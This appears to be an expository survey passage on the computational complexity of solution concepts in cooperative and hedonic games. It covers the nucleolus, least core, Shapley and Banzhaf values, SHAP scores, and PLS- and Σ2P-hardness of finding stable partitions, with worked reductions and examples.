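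### The nucleolus and voluntary participation

The nucleolus can be computed with at most n linear programs, even though its definition compares lists with an entry for nearly every coalition. The first program finds the imputations that minimise the largest dissatisfaction. Some coalitions receive the same total in all of these imputations. The next program keeps those totals fixed and minimises the largest dissatisfaction among the other coalitions. Each round fixes at least one total that does not follow from the earlier ones, so eventually only one imputation remains.

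Each program can have exponentially many constraints, and there can be exponentially many fixed coalitions. In *On the Complexity of Compact Coalitional Games*, Greco, Malizia and colleagues use Helly's theorem to answer questions about the constraints with an NP oracle. Instead of listing the fixed coalitions, they store a small set of equations from which all the fixed totals follow. The nucleolus can therefore be computed with polynomially many oracle queries. Because the nucleolus always lies in the bargaining set, finding a member of that set takes no more queries than this, even though testing whether a given imputation belongs to the set is Π₂ᴾ-complete.

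In graph games, the difficulty comes from the requirement that each player get at least what it could earn alone. Without this requirement, the nucleolus rule gives the pre-nucleolus, which is the half-and-half allocation φ. Under any allocation, the dissatisfactions of S and its complement add up to −cut(S), and φ divides this sum equally between them. Among the coalitions whose totals change under another allocation, take one with the largest dissatisfaction under φ. Either its dissatisfaction or its complement's rises, so the other allocation has a worse list of dissatisfactions.

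If φ gives nobody a negative share, it is also the nucleolus. But in the three-city game where the roads earn 3, 2 and −4, φ = (2.5, −0.5, −1), and cities 2 and 3 would each do better alone. The nucleolus is (1, 0, 0). The most dissatisfied coalition under any imputation is {1, 2}, whose dissatisfaction is 2 + x₃, so x₃ must be 0. The next is {1, 3}, whose dissatisfaction is 1 + x₂, so x₂ must also be 0.

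Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2014) show in *The Complexity of the Nucleolus in Compact Games* that testing whether an imputation is the nucleolus is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, whereas computing φ is easy. They describe their hardness result as a measure of the computation that voluntary participation requires. Earlier papers had shown that computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in spanning tree, threshold and flow games, but had not given a good upper bound.

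### Two copies of a formula on a tree

The hardness proof for the nucleolus uses two copies of a formula that share only the player p₁. *Supermodular Games on Social Networks* (Igarashi, 2017) applies the same idea to games where a coalition can form only if its members are connected in a network. The network does not determine the coalitions' values, which can come from any fast procedure.

Igarashi's network is a tree with two centres. Each centre has its own leaf for every variable except p₁, and a single player for p₁ is joined to both. A coalition of one centre and some variables earns the sum of 2ⁱ over those variables if the formula holds when exactly those variables are true. The grand coalition earns 1, and every other coalition earns nothing. The formula is satisfiable, but neither the all-true nor the all-false assignment satisfies it.

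The two copies of the largest satisfying assignment are the most dissatisfied coalitions under every imputation, because they earn at least 2 more than any other coalition and there is only 1 to divide. If p₁ is true in that assignment, the player p₁ is the only member the two coalitions share. Giving that player the whole 1 lowers both dissatisfactions by 1, and no other imputation lowers both by as much. If p₁ is false, the player p₁ belongs to neither coalition, so dividing the 1 equally between the two coalitions is better than giving it to p₁.

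The imputation that gives everything to p₁ is therefore in the least core exactly when p₁ is true in the largest satisfying assignment. The same is true of the kernel and the nucleolus, so testing membership in any of the three is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Finding an element of any of them is just as hard, since we can then check whether p₁ receives everything.

A simpler game on a star shows that the least core can be hard to find even when a core allocation is obvious. The centre has a leaf for each variable and one extra leaf d. A coalition of the centre and a non-empty set of variable leaves earns 1 if making exactly those variables true satisfies the formula. The grand coalition also earns 1, and every other coalition earns 0. The allocation that gives everything to the centre is always in the core, because no coalition earns anything without the centre.

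- If the formula is unsatisfiable, only the grand coalition earns anything, and the least core consists of the equal split alone.
- If some assignment with at least one true variable satisfies it, a coalition without d can earn 1. This coalition is dissatisfied with the equal split, which is then not in the least core.

An algorithm that finds a least core allocation therefore decides SAT, if we check the all-false assignment separately. This does not answer Schulz and Uhan's open question about supermodular costs, because the values in the star game must depend on an arbitrary formula.

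Restricting the graph to a tree does not make these problems easier, because the formula is part of the value function. Greco and colleagues showed how to test membership in the kernel in polynomial time when the values come from the graph's edges, as in Deng and Papadimitriou's games, and the graph has bounded treewidth and small weights. They left open whether this extends to marginal contribution nets, and whether bounded treewidth also makes membership in the bargaining set easy to test.

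### Few types of player, and games of matching

Large games often have only a few types of player. Two players have the same type if exchanging one for the other never changes a coalition's value. *Hard and Easy k-Typed Compact Coalitional Games* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues) proves that, when the number of types is fixed and each player's type is known, we can test whether an outcome is in the kernel and compute the nucleolus in polynomial time. With 100 players, 50 of each of two types, a coalition's value depends only on how many of each type it contains, so there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Players of the same type get equal shares in the nucleolus because it is unique, and exchanging unequal shares would produce a second one.

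Testing the core, kernel or nucleolus is coNP-hard under randomised reductions, even when there are only a few types of player, if the algorithm is not given each player's type.

Another approach is to look for games in which the most dissatisfied coalition is easy to find. Maggiorano and colleagues do this with supermodular profits, and *A General Framework for Computing the Nucleolus Via Dynamic Programming* (2020) does it for games where a dynamic program finds that coalition, such as weighted voting games with small weights.

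In a matching game, the players are the nodes of a graph, and a coalition earns the weight of the best matching among its members. The nucleolus is harder to compute for these games, but Könemann and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm in 2020, which the survey *The Complexity of Matching Games* (2022) describes. If the core is non-empty, the least core needs only the constraints for single players and pairs, because a larger coalition earns its weight from separate pairs. Games with an empty core required a new, compact description of the least core.

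In October 2026, Aziz and Csáji answered the corresponding question for the nucleon, which applies the nucleolus's worst-first rule to each coalition's payoff as a fraction of its stand-alone value. Their algorithm computes the nucleon in polynomial time for ordinary matching games, using maximum-weight matchings, shortest paths and minimum-cost flows. If players can have up to three partners, computing any nucleon allocation is NP-hard, even when every edge has weight 1. With at most two partners, they reduce the problem to another graph problem, Shortest Non-Zero Cycle.

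## Counting satisfying assignments and the Shapley and Banzhaf values

The core, the kernel and the nucleolus depend on extreme coalitions, which a SAT solver can search for one at a time. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average over every coalition a player could join, so computing them requires counting coalitions. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula appears to be much harder than finding one.

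### Two averages

A player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S of other players is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Banzhaf value of i is the plain average of this number over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions. The Shapley value averages over orders of arrival instead. The players ahead of i are exactly the members of S in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders, so

Shapley value of i = Σ (|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

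In the hospital game, a hospital contributes 0 to the empty coalition, 5 to either of the other hospitals alone and 1 to the two together. Its Banzhaf value is (0 + 5 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.75. Its Shapley value is (0 + 5 + 1)/3 = 2, because it is equally likely to arrive first, second or third. The three Banzhaf values add up to 8.25, but the hospitals have only 6 to divide, so these values measure influence and are not an allocation.

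The Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages that depend little on any single coalition. In a game with 100 players where every coalition earns 0 or 1, changing the value of one coalition can empty the core but changes no Banzhaf value by more than 2⁻⁹⁹.

Both values are easy to compute in a graph game. The Shapley value is the allocation φ, which splits each edge's weight equally between its two endpoints. The Banzhaf value is the same, because the other endpoint of each edge is present in half of all coalitions. Deng and Papadimitriou extend the Shapley formula to weights on sets of k players, giving each member 1/k of the set's weight. The Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the weight.

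The Shapley value is no harder to compute for the rules of a marginal contribution net. If a rule requires p players to be present and q to be absent, a required player triggers it by arriving after the other p − 1 and before all q. In a random order, this has probability (p − 1)!q!/(p + q)!. Each hospital belongs to two rules that add 5 for a pair and to the rule that subtracts 9 for all three, so its Shapley value is 5/2 + 5/2 − 9/3 = 2, as before.

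### A player who completes a formula

The Shapley value is hard to compute in a marginal contribution net whose rules can have any Boolean formula as a pattern, even if there is only one rule. *A Tractable and Expressive Class of Marginal Contribution Nets and Its Applications* (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2008) proves this by a reduction from SAT. Take a formula F with n variables, make each variable a player, and add a player z. A coalition earns 1 if it contains z and F is satisfied by setting the coalition's other members to true and all remaining variables to false. Otherwise it earns 0.

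The marginal contribution of z to a coalition S is then 1 if S satisfies F and 0 if it does not. Write #F for the number of satisfying assignments and #ₖF for the number with exactly k true variables. The two values of z are

Banzhaf value = #F/2ⁿ,  
Shapley value = Σ #ₖF · k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n.

For example, let F be "exactly one of a and b". Two of the four assignments satisfy it, so the Banzhaf value of z is 1/2. Player z completes the formula only when it arrives second, which happens in two of the six orders of a, b and z, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

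The Shapley and Banzhaf values of z are both positive exactly when F is satisfiable. An algorithm that approximates either value to within a finite factor, however large, must return 0 when the value is 0 and a positive number otherwise, so it would decide SAT. No such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

### Recovering the exact count

The class #P consists of the problems of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us solve every problem in #P in polynomial time. Counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula is the standard example. Every #P-hard problem is also NP-hard, since we can tell from the count whether any certificate exists, but counting can be hard even when finding a certificate is trivial. For example, we can satisfy an OR of ANDs by making true any one AND that doesn't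 contain both a variable and its negation, yet counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-hard.

Computing the Banzhaf value is #P-hard because multiplying z's Banzhaf value by 2ⁿ gives #F. The proof for the Shapley value needs another step because that value weights assignments by their number of true variables. For example, if F is "neither a nor b", z contributes only when it arrives first, so its Shapley value is again 1/3, even though this formula has one satisfying assignment instead of two.

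We can separate the counts by adding j more players, all of whom must be present for a coalition to earn anything. The Shapley value of z becomes

Σ #ₖF · (k + j)!(n − k)!/(n + j + 1)!.

With j = 1, "exactly one of a and b" gives 1/6 and "neither a nor b" gives 1/12. In general, setting j to 0, 1, …, n gives n + 1 linear equations that uniquely determine the n + 1 unknown counts. These counts add up to #F, so computing the Shapley value is also #P-hard.

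Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023), in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, prove a more general equivalence for games in which a coalition earns 1 when it satisfies F itself. Computing Shapley values and counting satisfying assignments reduce to each other in polynomial time for any class of formulas that is closed under replacing a variable with an OR of new variables. Part of their proof replaces every variable with an OR of ℓ new ones. Each satisfying assignment of F with k true variables then corresponds to (2^ℓ − 1)ᵏ satisfying assignments of the new formula, so the total counts for several values of ℓ determine each #ₖF.

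The equivalence also turns counting algorithms into algorithms for the Shapley value. Suppose 2n workers form n pairs, the two workers in each pair have identical skills, and a job needs at least one worker from each pair. Elkind and colleagues show that describing this game takes exponentially many ordinary rules with non-negative values, but only one formula, in which each worker appears once. The number of successful coalitions of size k is the coefficient of tᵏ in (2t + t²)ⁿ. For two pairs, this polynomial is 4t² + 4t³ + t⁴. Their algorithm does this kind of multiplication for any formula in which no player appears twice, so it computes all the Shapley values in polynomial time.

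### Games in which a new member never hurts

In the game built from "exactly one of a and b", the coalition of a and z loses all its value when b joins, and the grand coalition earns nothing. Voting rules and most models of production are monotone, meaning that a new member never lowers a coalition's value, so a hardness proof that relies on such losses might have little bearing on them.

If F contains no negations, the same construction gives a monotone game. Setting every variable to true satisfies F, so z's Shapley and Banzhaf values are always positive and testing for zero is trivial. Computing either value exactly is still #P-hard, because counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard even for an OR of pairs "xᵢ and yⱼ", as Kara and colleagues note.

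The two values now differ in how hard they are to approximate. The Shapley value of z is at least 1/(n + 1), because z completes F whenever it arrives last. Its Banzhaf value can be exponentially small. Roth (1993) proves in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted classes of formulas he studies, which include monotone ones.

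A reduction from maximum independent set shows why. Each node of a graph gets a variable, and each edge between nodes u and v gets the clause "u or v", so the false variables in a satisfying assignment form an independent set. An AND of ℓ new variables then replaces each variable. It is false in M = 2^ℓ − 1 ways and true in only one, so each independent set of k nodes contributes M^k satisfying assignments. The five-cycle has one empty independent set, five with one node and five with two, which gives 1 + 5M + 5M² satisfying assignments, or about 5.2 million when ℓ = 10. Even an estimate 200 times too large would be below M³, which rules out an independent set of three nodes. For large enough ℓ, an estimate within any constant factor is enough to determine the size of the largest independent set in any graph, which is NP-hard to compute. The Banzhaf value of z is therefore NP-hard to approximate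 within any constant factor, even in monotone games.

The Shapley value is just as hard to approximate for players who might never matter. Starting from any formula in clause form, create two players for each variable p, one for "p" and one for "not p", and add z. A coalition wins, and earns 1, in either of two cases:

- It contains both players for some variable.
- It contains z and at least one literal from every clause.

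This game is monotone. Player z makes a difference only to a coalition that has a literal from every clause and no contradictory pair, and such a coalition defines a satisfying assignment. For the formula

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not p or not q),

z matters only to the coalition of "not p" and "q". Its Banzhaf value is 1/16 and its Shapley value is 1/30. If we add the clause (p or not q), the formula becomes unsatisfiable and both values fall to zero. So for monotone games too, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a finite approximation factor for either value unless P = NP.

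### Parties with votes but no power

Weighted voting games have the same difficulty. In *Computational Complexity of Weighted Threshold Games*, Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues take a PARTITION instance whose numbers sum to 2K and use the numbers as players' weights. They then add a player of weight 1 and set the quota at K + 1. The new player turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if the coalition weighs exactly K, so its value is positive if and only if the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums.

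With weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new player turns {1, 4} and {2, 3}, which each weigh 5, into winning coalitions. Its Banzhaf value is 2/16 = 1/8 and its Shapley value is 1/15. With weights 2, 2, 2 and 4, no coalition of the other players weighs 5, so the new player has no power even though it holds one of the eleven votes.

Deng and Papadimitriou use the same construction to prove that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete in these games. They choose instances in which every solution contains the same number k of players, as both solutions do in the example. The Shapley value is then the number of solutions times k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, so a single Shapley value determines the number of solutions.

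As with the least core of these games, the difficulty comes from large weights. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) describes algorithms that compute the Banzhaf values of all n players in time on the order of nq and their Shapley values in time on the order of n²q, where q is the quota.

In *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) prove that deciding whether a party has more power in one weighted voting game than in another is complete for PP, the class that includes questions such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. They also show that the two values differ slightly. A reduction can make the number of coalitions to which a player matters, which determines the Banzhaf value, equal to the number of solutions of any problem in #P, but no reduction can do this for the number of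 orders in which the player matters, which determines the Shapley value. Each coalition of k other players to which the player matters contributes k!(n − k − 1)! orders. This is always even when there are n ≥ 4 players, so the number of orders can never equal a large odd count.

### What sampling guarantees

Random sampling estimates either value quickly if we measure the error as a difference instead of a ratio. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, study games in which every coalition either wins or loses. To estimate a player's Banzhaf value, they draw random coalitions and record how often the player turns a losing coalition into a winning one. For the Shapley value, they draw random orders. The estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

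ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Estimating a value to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes 18,445 samples, regardless of the number of players. If marginal contributions range over an interval of width R instead of 1, the number of samples is multiplied by R².

In experiments on random voting games with 10 to 13 players, Bachrach and colleagues allowed errors of 0.025 or 0.05 and found average errors between 0.004 and 0.011. About a quarter of the prescribed samples was usually enough. They used small games because they needed the exact values for comparison, and these took too long to compute for larger games.

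This guarantee is compatible with the hardness of approximation. Suppose F has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment. The Banzhaf value of z is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and sampling will almost certainly return 0. This estimate is correct to 30 decimal places, but its ratio to the true value is zero, and finding the one assignment by chance would take about 10³⁰ samples. An error of 1 per cent of the total may well be acceptable when dividing a sum of money, but the estimate does not help decide whether a small party has any power.

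The guarantee requires randomness. Bachrach and colleagues prove that a deterministic algorithm that can only query coalition values needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n queries to bring the error in the Banzhaf value below a constant times 1/√n. In their proof, a player matters to exactly half of the coalitions of one middle size, and an algorithm that makes fewer queries may query only the other half. They also prove that no randomised algorithm that makes polynomially many queries can achieve errors smaller than every inverse polynomial. Both bounds hold even if P = NP.

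Sampling does give a guaranteed ratio when a value is either zero or not too small. Database research calls this condition the gap property. The players there are the facts in a database, and a coalition earns 1 if its facts make the answer to a query "yes". *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) shows that, for a fixed query that only requires certain facts to be present together, every Shapley value is either zero or at least the inverse of a polynomial, so enough samples give any desired ratio. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that the property can fail when a query also requires some facts to be absent.

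According to *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (2022), sampling can approximate the Shapley value for queries about paths in a network to within any desired ratio if the query limits the length of the paths. If it does not, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a finite ratio unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms. An edge has a nonzero Shapley value only if it lies on a path from source to sink that visits no node twice, and testing this in a directed network is NP-hard. So in the path games whose least core value is 1 − 1/k, that value is easy to compute, but it is hard to tell whether an edge has a Shapley value of zero.

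### SHAP scores

SHAP scores use the Shapley value to explain a machine-learning model's prediction on a given input. The players are the input's features, and a coalition earns the model's expected output when its features keep their actual values and the others vary at random. The scores add up to the actual prediction minus the average prediction. For a yes-or-no model with n independent, evenly distributed binary features, this sum determines how many of the 2ⁿ inputs the model accepts, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, so computing the scores is at least as hard as counting. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that with independent features, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the average prediction. Both tasks take polynomial time for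 linear regression and decision trees but are #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units. Arenas and colleagues also show that, unless NP = RP, the scores cannot be efficiently approximated within a constant relative error even for an OR of pairs of variables, although random sampling easily approximates the number of satisfying assignments of such a formula. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, show that the scores are tractable for binarised neural networks of fixed width but remain hard for those of constant depth. For neural networks in general, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact scores.

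## Stable partitions from local MAX-CUT and SAT

Players in a hedonic game sort themselves into groups but have no total to divide, unlike players in the games so far. Each player cares only about who else is in its own group. Students forming project teams are an example. An outcome is a partition of the players, and the computational task is to find a stable one or decide whether one exists. Hardness proofs often start from a local version of MAX-CUT when a stable partition is guaranteed to exist, and from SAT when it may not.

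### Two kinds of stability

The most studied hedonic games are additively separable. Each player i assigns a number vᵢ(j) to every other player j, and its utility is the sum of these numbers over the other members of its group, so a player on its own gets 0. The game is symmetric if vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i) for every pair of players. A weighted graph then describes the game, as in Deng and Papadimitriou's graph games.

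A partition is Nash-stable if no player would prefer to be alone or to move to another group, whether or not that group would accept the player. A coalition S blocks a partition if all members of S prefer it to their current groups, and a partition is core-stable if no coalition blocks it.

The three-city game where the roads earn 3, 2 and −4 has an empty core, but as a hedonic game it has a partition that is stable in both senses, with cities 1 and 2 together and city 3 alone.

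A partition can also be Nash-stable without being core-stable. Suppose four players stand in a row, neighbours value each other at 5, 6 and 5, and all other pairs value each other at −10. The partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} is Nash-stable, because anyone who switched groups would join at least one player they value at −10. But players 2 and 3 block it, because each gets 5 now and would get 6 if they formed their own group.

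### Why symmetric players always settle

When a player moves to a new group, the total weight of edges inside groups loses the player's edges to its old group and gains its edges to the new one, so it changes by exactly as much as the player's utility. Every improving move therefore raises this total. Since there are finitely many partitions, the improving moves must end, and they can end only at a Nash-stable partition.

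Without symmetry, the argument fails even for two players. If the first values the second at 1 and the second values the first at −1, the first joins whenever they are apart and the second leaves whenever they are together.

The argument gives an algorithm that keeps making improving moves. With whole-number weights, each move raises the total by at least 1, so the algorithm makes few moves if the weights are small. It may make exponentially many moves if the weights have many digits.

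Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class PLS, for "polynomial local search", to study such problems. A problem in PLS has a set of candidate solutions, each with a value and some neighbours, and three polynomial-time algorithms. One produces a starting solution, another computes the value of any solution, and the third finds a better neighbour or reports that there is none. The task is to find a local optimum, a solution with no better neighbour. A problem is PLS-complete if every problem in PLS reduces to it in a way that translates its local optima back into local optima of the original problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would solve all of PLS in polynomial time, whether or not it worked by making improving moves.

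PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If SAT could be reduced to a problem in PLS, a local optimum would be a short certificate of the answer even for an unsatisfiable formula, so NP would equal coNP.

### Forcing exactly two groups

Local MAX-CUT is the problem of finding a cut whose weight no single node can increase by changing sides. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved it PLS-complete. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) reduces it to finding a Nash-stable partition.

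If each edge of the MAX-CUT instance has weight −c(i, j), connected players dislike each other. If there were exactly two groups, a player would prefer the one to which its edges had less total weight under c, and moving there would increase the weight of the cut. The stable partitions would then be the locally optimal cuts. But the number of groups is not limited, and the partition into single players is trivially stable because no player likes any other.

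Gairing and Savani therefore add two players, s and t, whom they call supernodes.

- Each original player has an edge of weight W to s and another to t, where W is larger than the sum of all the c(i, j).
- The edge between s and t has weight −M, where M is larger than nW and n is the number of original players.

If s and t were in the same group, each would have negative utility, because even the friendship of all n players could not offset −M, so any stable partition separates them. An original player in a group with neither s nor t would gain by joining either, because W outweighs all its enemies. There are therefore exactly two groups, and the supernodes don't affect which one a player prefers, because it gets the same W from either. Deng and Papadimitriou's reduction to core emptiness adds a similar pair of nodes for a different purpose.

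### Four nodes

We take a cycle on nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in which edges 12 and 34 have weight 1 and edges 23 and 41 have weight 2. The weights add up to 6, so we can set W = 7 and M = 29. We start with all four players in the same group as s, while t is alone.

| Move | Mover's utility before | After | Weight of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 |
| 1 joins t | 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 | 7 | 3 |
| then 2 joins t | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 4 |
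| or instead 3 joins t | 7 − 2 − 1 = 4 | 7 | 6 |

Each move raises the mover's payoff by exactly the increase in the cut's weight. If player 2 makes the second move, the groups become {1, 2, t} and {3, 4, s}. Each of the four players then gets 6 and would get 5 by switching, so the partition is stable, with a cut of weight 4. If player 3 moves instead, the cut has the maximum weight, 6.

Both partitions are correct answers here. The earlier reductions from MAX-CUT depended on the size of a maximum cut, but here a local optimum always exists and any one will do, even if it cuts only half the total weight. An approximation algorithm does not help, because even in a cut close to the maximum, moving a single node to the other side may still increase the weight.

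### How long the players may take

From a start like the one in the table, neither supernode ever wants to move and no player wants to be alone, so the players' moves are exactly the improving changes of side in the graph. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) summarises how the possible number of moves depends on the maximum number of neighbours. If every node has at most three neighbours, the number of moves is at most quadratic in the number of nodes. With at most four, there are graphs and starting cuts from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. Local MAX-CUT is PLS-complete with at most five neighbours, but whether it is PLS-complete with at most four is open.

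A local optimum can be easy to find even when local improvement takes exponentially many steps. Heimann and colleagues construct a chain of 2n + 1 variables, each with five possible values, in which only one improving move is available at every step before the last. The sequence from the all-zero assignment has 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 moves, which is 8,185 for 21 variables. Yet dynamic programming finds the global optimum of any such chain in polynomial time. A problem's PLS-completeness is evidence that no method can always find a local optimum in polynomial time.

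When weights are small, finding one stable partition is easy, but finding several is not. *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi, 2025) proves that finding two locally optimal cuts is NP-hard even when every edge has weight 1 and parallel edges are allowed. In Gairing and Savani's game, each such cut gives two stable partitions, because s and t can be swapped. Finding three stable partitions is therefore NP-hard even in symmetric games with small weights.

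### Consent and limits on size

The two-supernode construction does not work for individual stability, where a player can join a group only if nobody in it objects. Gairing and Savani show that an individually stable partition is easy to find when there can be at most two groups. They prove that the general problem is still PLS-complete, using a much longer reduction that builds Boolean circuits out of players who each dislike at most one other player.

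The problem becomes easy if a player can move only when, among the players with an opinion about it, a majority in the old group want it to leave and a majority in the new group want it to join. Leaving a group where the majority want the player to leave raises the number of friendly pairs inside groups minus the number of hostile ones, and so does joining a group where the majority want the player to join. This difference lies between −n(n − 1)/2 and n(n − 1)/2, so there are at most n(n − 1) moves, however large the weights.

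Restricting which groups can form need not make the problem easier. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) shows that finding a Nash-stable partition remains PLS-complete when groups must be connected in a star-shaped network. Only the centre's group can then have more than one member, so one extra player is enough to encode a cut. If the centre and player i value each other at half of i's total edge weight, i wants to be in the centre's group exactly when more than half of that weight leads to players outside it. *Compensation Design* (2026) also adds one player to a local MAX-CUT instance to prove that finding a pure Nash equilibrium in a game with submodular valuations is PLS-complete.

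Limits on group size can leave a game with no stable partition. Suppose three friends value each other at 1, a stranger is worth 0 to everyone and values everyone at 0, and groups must have two or three members. Every permitted partition consists of two pairs, so one friend is always with the stranger and would rather join the other two. Symmetric values do not prevent this, because the move would leave the stranger alone, and players cannot go on improving from a partition that is not permitted. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, prove that symmetric games do have a stable partition if players may not leave a group that would become too small. Without symmetry, they show that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete whenever the lower limit is at least 2 and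 the upper limit is at least 4 and larger than the lower limit.

### A game with no stable partition, and how to repair it

A reduction from SAT needs games that are stable only under some condition. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives a five-player game with no core-stable partition. Players 0 to 4 sit in a circle, and each values the next player at 1, the previous one at 2 and the other two at −4.

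Any group of three or more contains someone who would rather be alone, so a core-stable partition could contain only pairs of neighbours and single players. Two neighbours who are both single would pair up. That leaves one single player, say 0, and the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. But player 1 gets 1 from player 2 and would get 2 from player 0. Player 0 would also gain from pairing with player 1, so {0, 1} blocks this partition.

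Now add an outsider whom player 0 values at 3 and players 1 to 4 value at −4. The outsider values player 0 at 1 and players 1 to 4 at −4. The partition {0, outsider}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} is core-stable. Player 1 would still prefer to be with player 0, but player 0 no longer wants to change. If the outsider can join a coalition it prefers elsewhere, however, the original five-player game is as unstable as before.

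Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, attach a nine-player table of this kind to every clause of a formula. Each clause has three literals, and each variable occurs twice plain and twice negated. Every third player's favourite outsider is one of the clause's literals. If at least one literal joins its player at the table, the remaining players can form a stable arrangement of pairs and singles; otherwise, the table has no stable arrangement.

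The reduction must also prevent the literals from supporting contradictory clauses. For a variable p, let p₁ and p₂ be the players for its positive occurrences, and n₁ and n₂ the players for its negated occurrences. Two further players, a and b, compete with the clauses for these four players.

| Player | Friends, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| p₁ | a, n₂, its clause |
| n₁ | a, p₂, its clause |
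| p₂ | b, n₁, its clause |
| n₂ | b, p₁, its clause |
| a | p₁ and n₁ equally |
| b | p₂ and n₂ equally |

A few helpers, ranked below a and b, rule out larger groups. If p₁ and n₁ both joined their clauses, a would have neither of them, and a and p₁ would leave together. If p₁ and n₂ both joined their clauses, they would leave to be with each other. The other two combinations fail in the same way. So in a stable partition, the literals that join clauses never contradict one another, and they define an assignment that satisfies every clause.

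Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, a and b pair with the false occurrences, and the true occurrences join their clauses. A true p₁ would prefer a, but a likes n₁ just as much, so it has no reason to switch. A core-stable partition therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### Many classes of game at once

Nothing in this proof depends on players adding up values. Peters and Elkind list what it requires of a player's preferences:

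- The player can rank its friends in any order, and ranks pairs accordingly.
- A group with enemies and no friends is no better than being alone.
- A group with one friend and at least one enemy, or with two friends and at least two enemies, is worse than being alone with any friend.

Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-hard for every class of games that can express such preferences, even if no player has more than three friends. These classes include additively separable games where enemies have large negative values, and games where players judge a group by its worst member. A variant of the theorem covers games where players judge a group by its average or median value, even if no value is negative. With averages, a stranger worth 0 acts as an enemy because adding them lowers the group's average. By contrast, if preferences are additive and no value is negative, putting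 everyone in one group is always stable.

For Nash stability, Peters and Elkind attach the unstable game to each variable instead of each clause. In one version, this game has only two players, a "stalker" and a player who wants to avoid the stalker. The second player escapes only by pairing with p₁ or n₁, and this choice sets the variable's truth value. The literals like their clauses best, so no clause stays alone, and other players ensure that the literal joining each clause is true. For additively separable games, *Computational Complexity in Additive Hedonic Games* had already proved that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete, even with small numbers.

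### One level above NP

A Nash-stable partition is its own certificate, since we can check every possible move by every player. By contrast, checking that a partition is core-stable means ruling out exponentially many coalitions, and this is coNP-complete. A core-stable partition exists if there is a partition such that no coalition blocks it. This condition has the same two quantifiers as the bargaining set, in reverse order, which places the existence problem in Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. Woeginger (2013), in *A hardness result for core stability in additive hedonic games*, proved that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is complete for this class.

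In *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, Peters (2015) extends the theorem to symmetric games in which each player assigns a non-zero value to at most ten others. The reduction is from the problem of deciding whether some setting of variables x makes a formula true for every setting of variables y. The partition encodes a setting of x, and a blocking coalition encodes a setting of y that makes the formula false.

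Peters writes the formula's negation as a set of clauses and creates one player for each clause. A clause player gets 30 when paired with its helper. The clause players are also arranged in a ring, and each values its two neighbours at 13 and any literal in its clause at 5. If they all leave their helpers and form a coalition that includes a literal from every clause, each gets at least 13 + 13 + 5 = 31. A clause player with no literal from its clause in the coalition would get only 26, so it would stay with its helper and break the ring.

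A true x-literal gets 4 in its present group and would get 5 from its clause, so it is willing to join a blocking coalition, while a false one already gets 10 and refuses. The y-literals are alone with utility 0, so any of them would join, but not together with its own negation. A blocking coalition therefore exists exactly when some setting of y satisfies all the clauses. In Peters and Elkind's reduction, a satisfied clause makes its table stable, whereas here satisfying all the clauses makes the partition unstable.

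Symmetry does not help because the potential argument covers only single moves. In the four-player row, players 2 and 3 both gained by leaving their partners at the same time, but this reduced the total weight inside groups from 10 to 6.

| Stable against, in additively separable games | Does a stable partition exist? | With symmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| One player moving (Nash) | NP-complete | always; finding one is PLS-complete |
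| One player moving, if the new group agrees | NP-complete | always; finding one is PLS-complete |
| One player moving, if both groups agree | always; polynomial time to find | always; polynomial time to find |
| A coalition leaving (core) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

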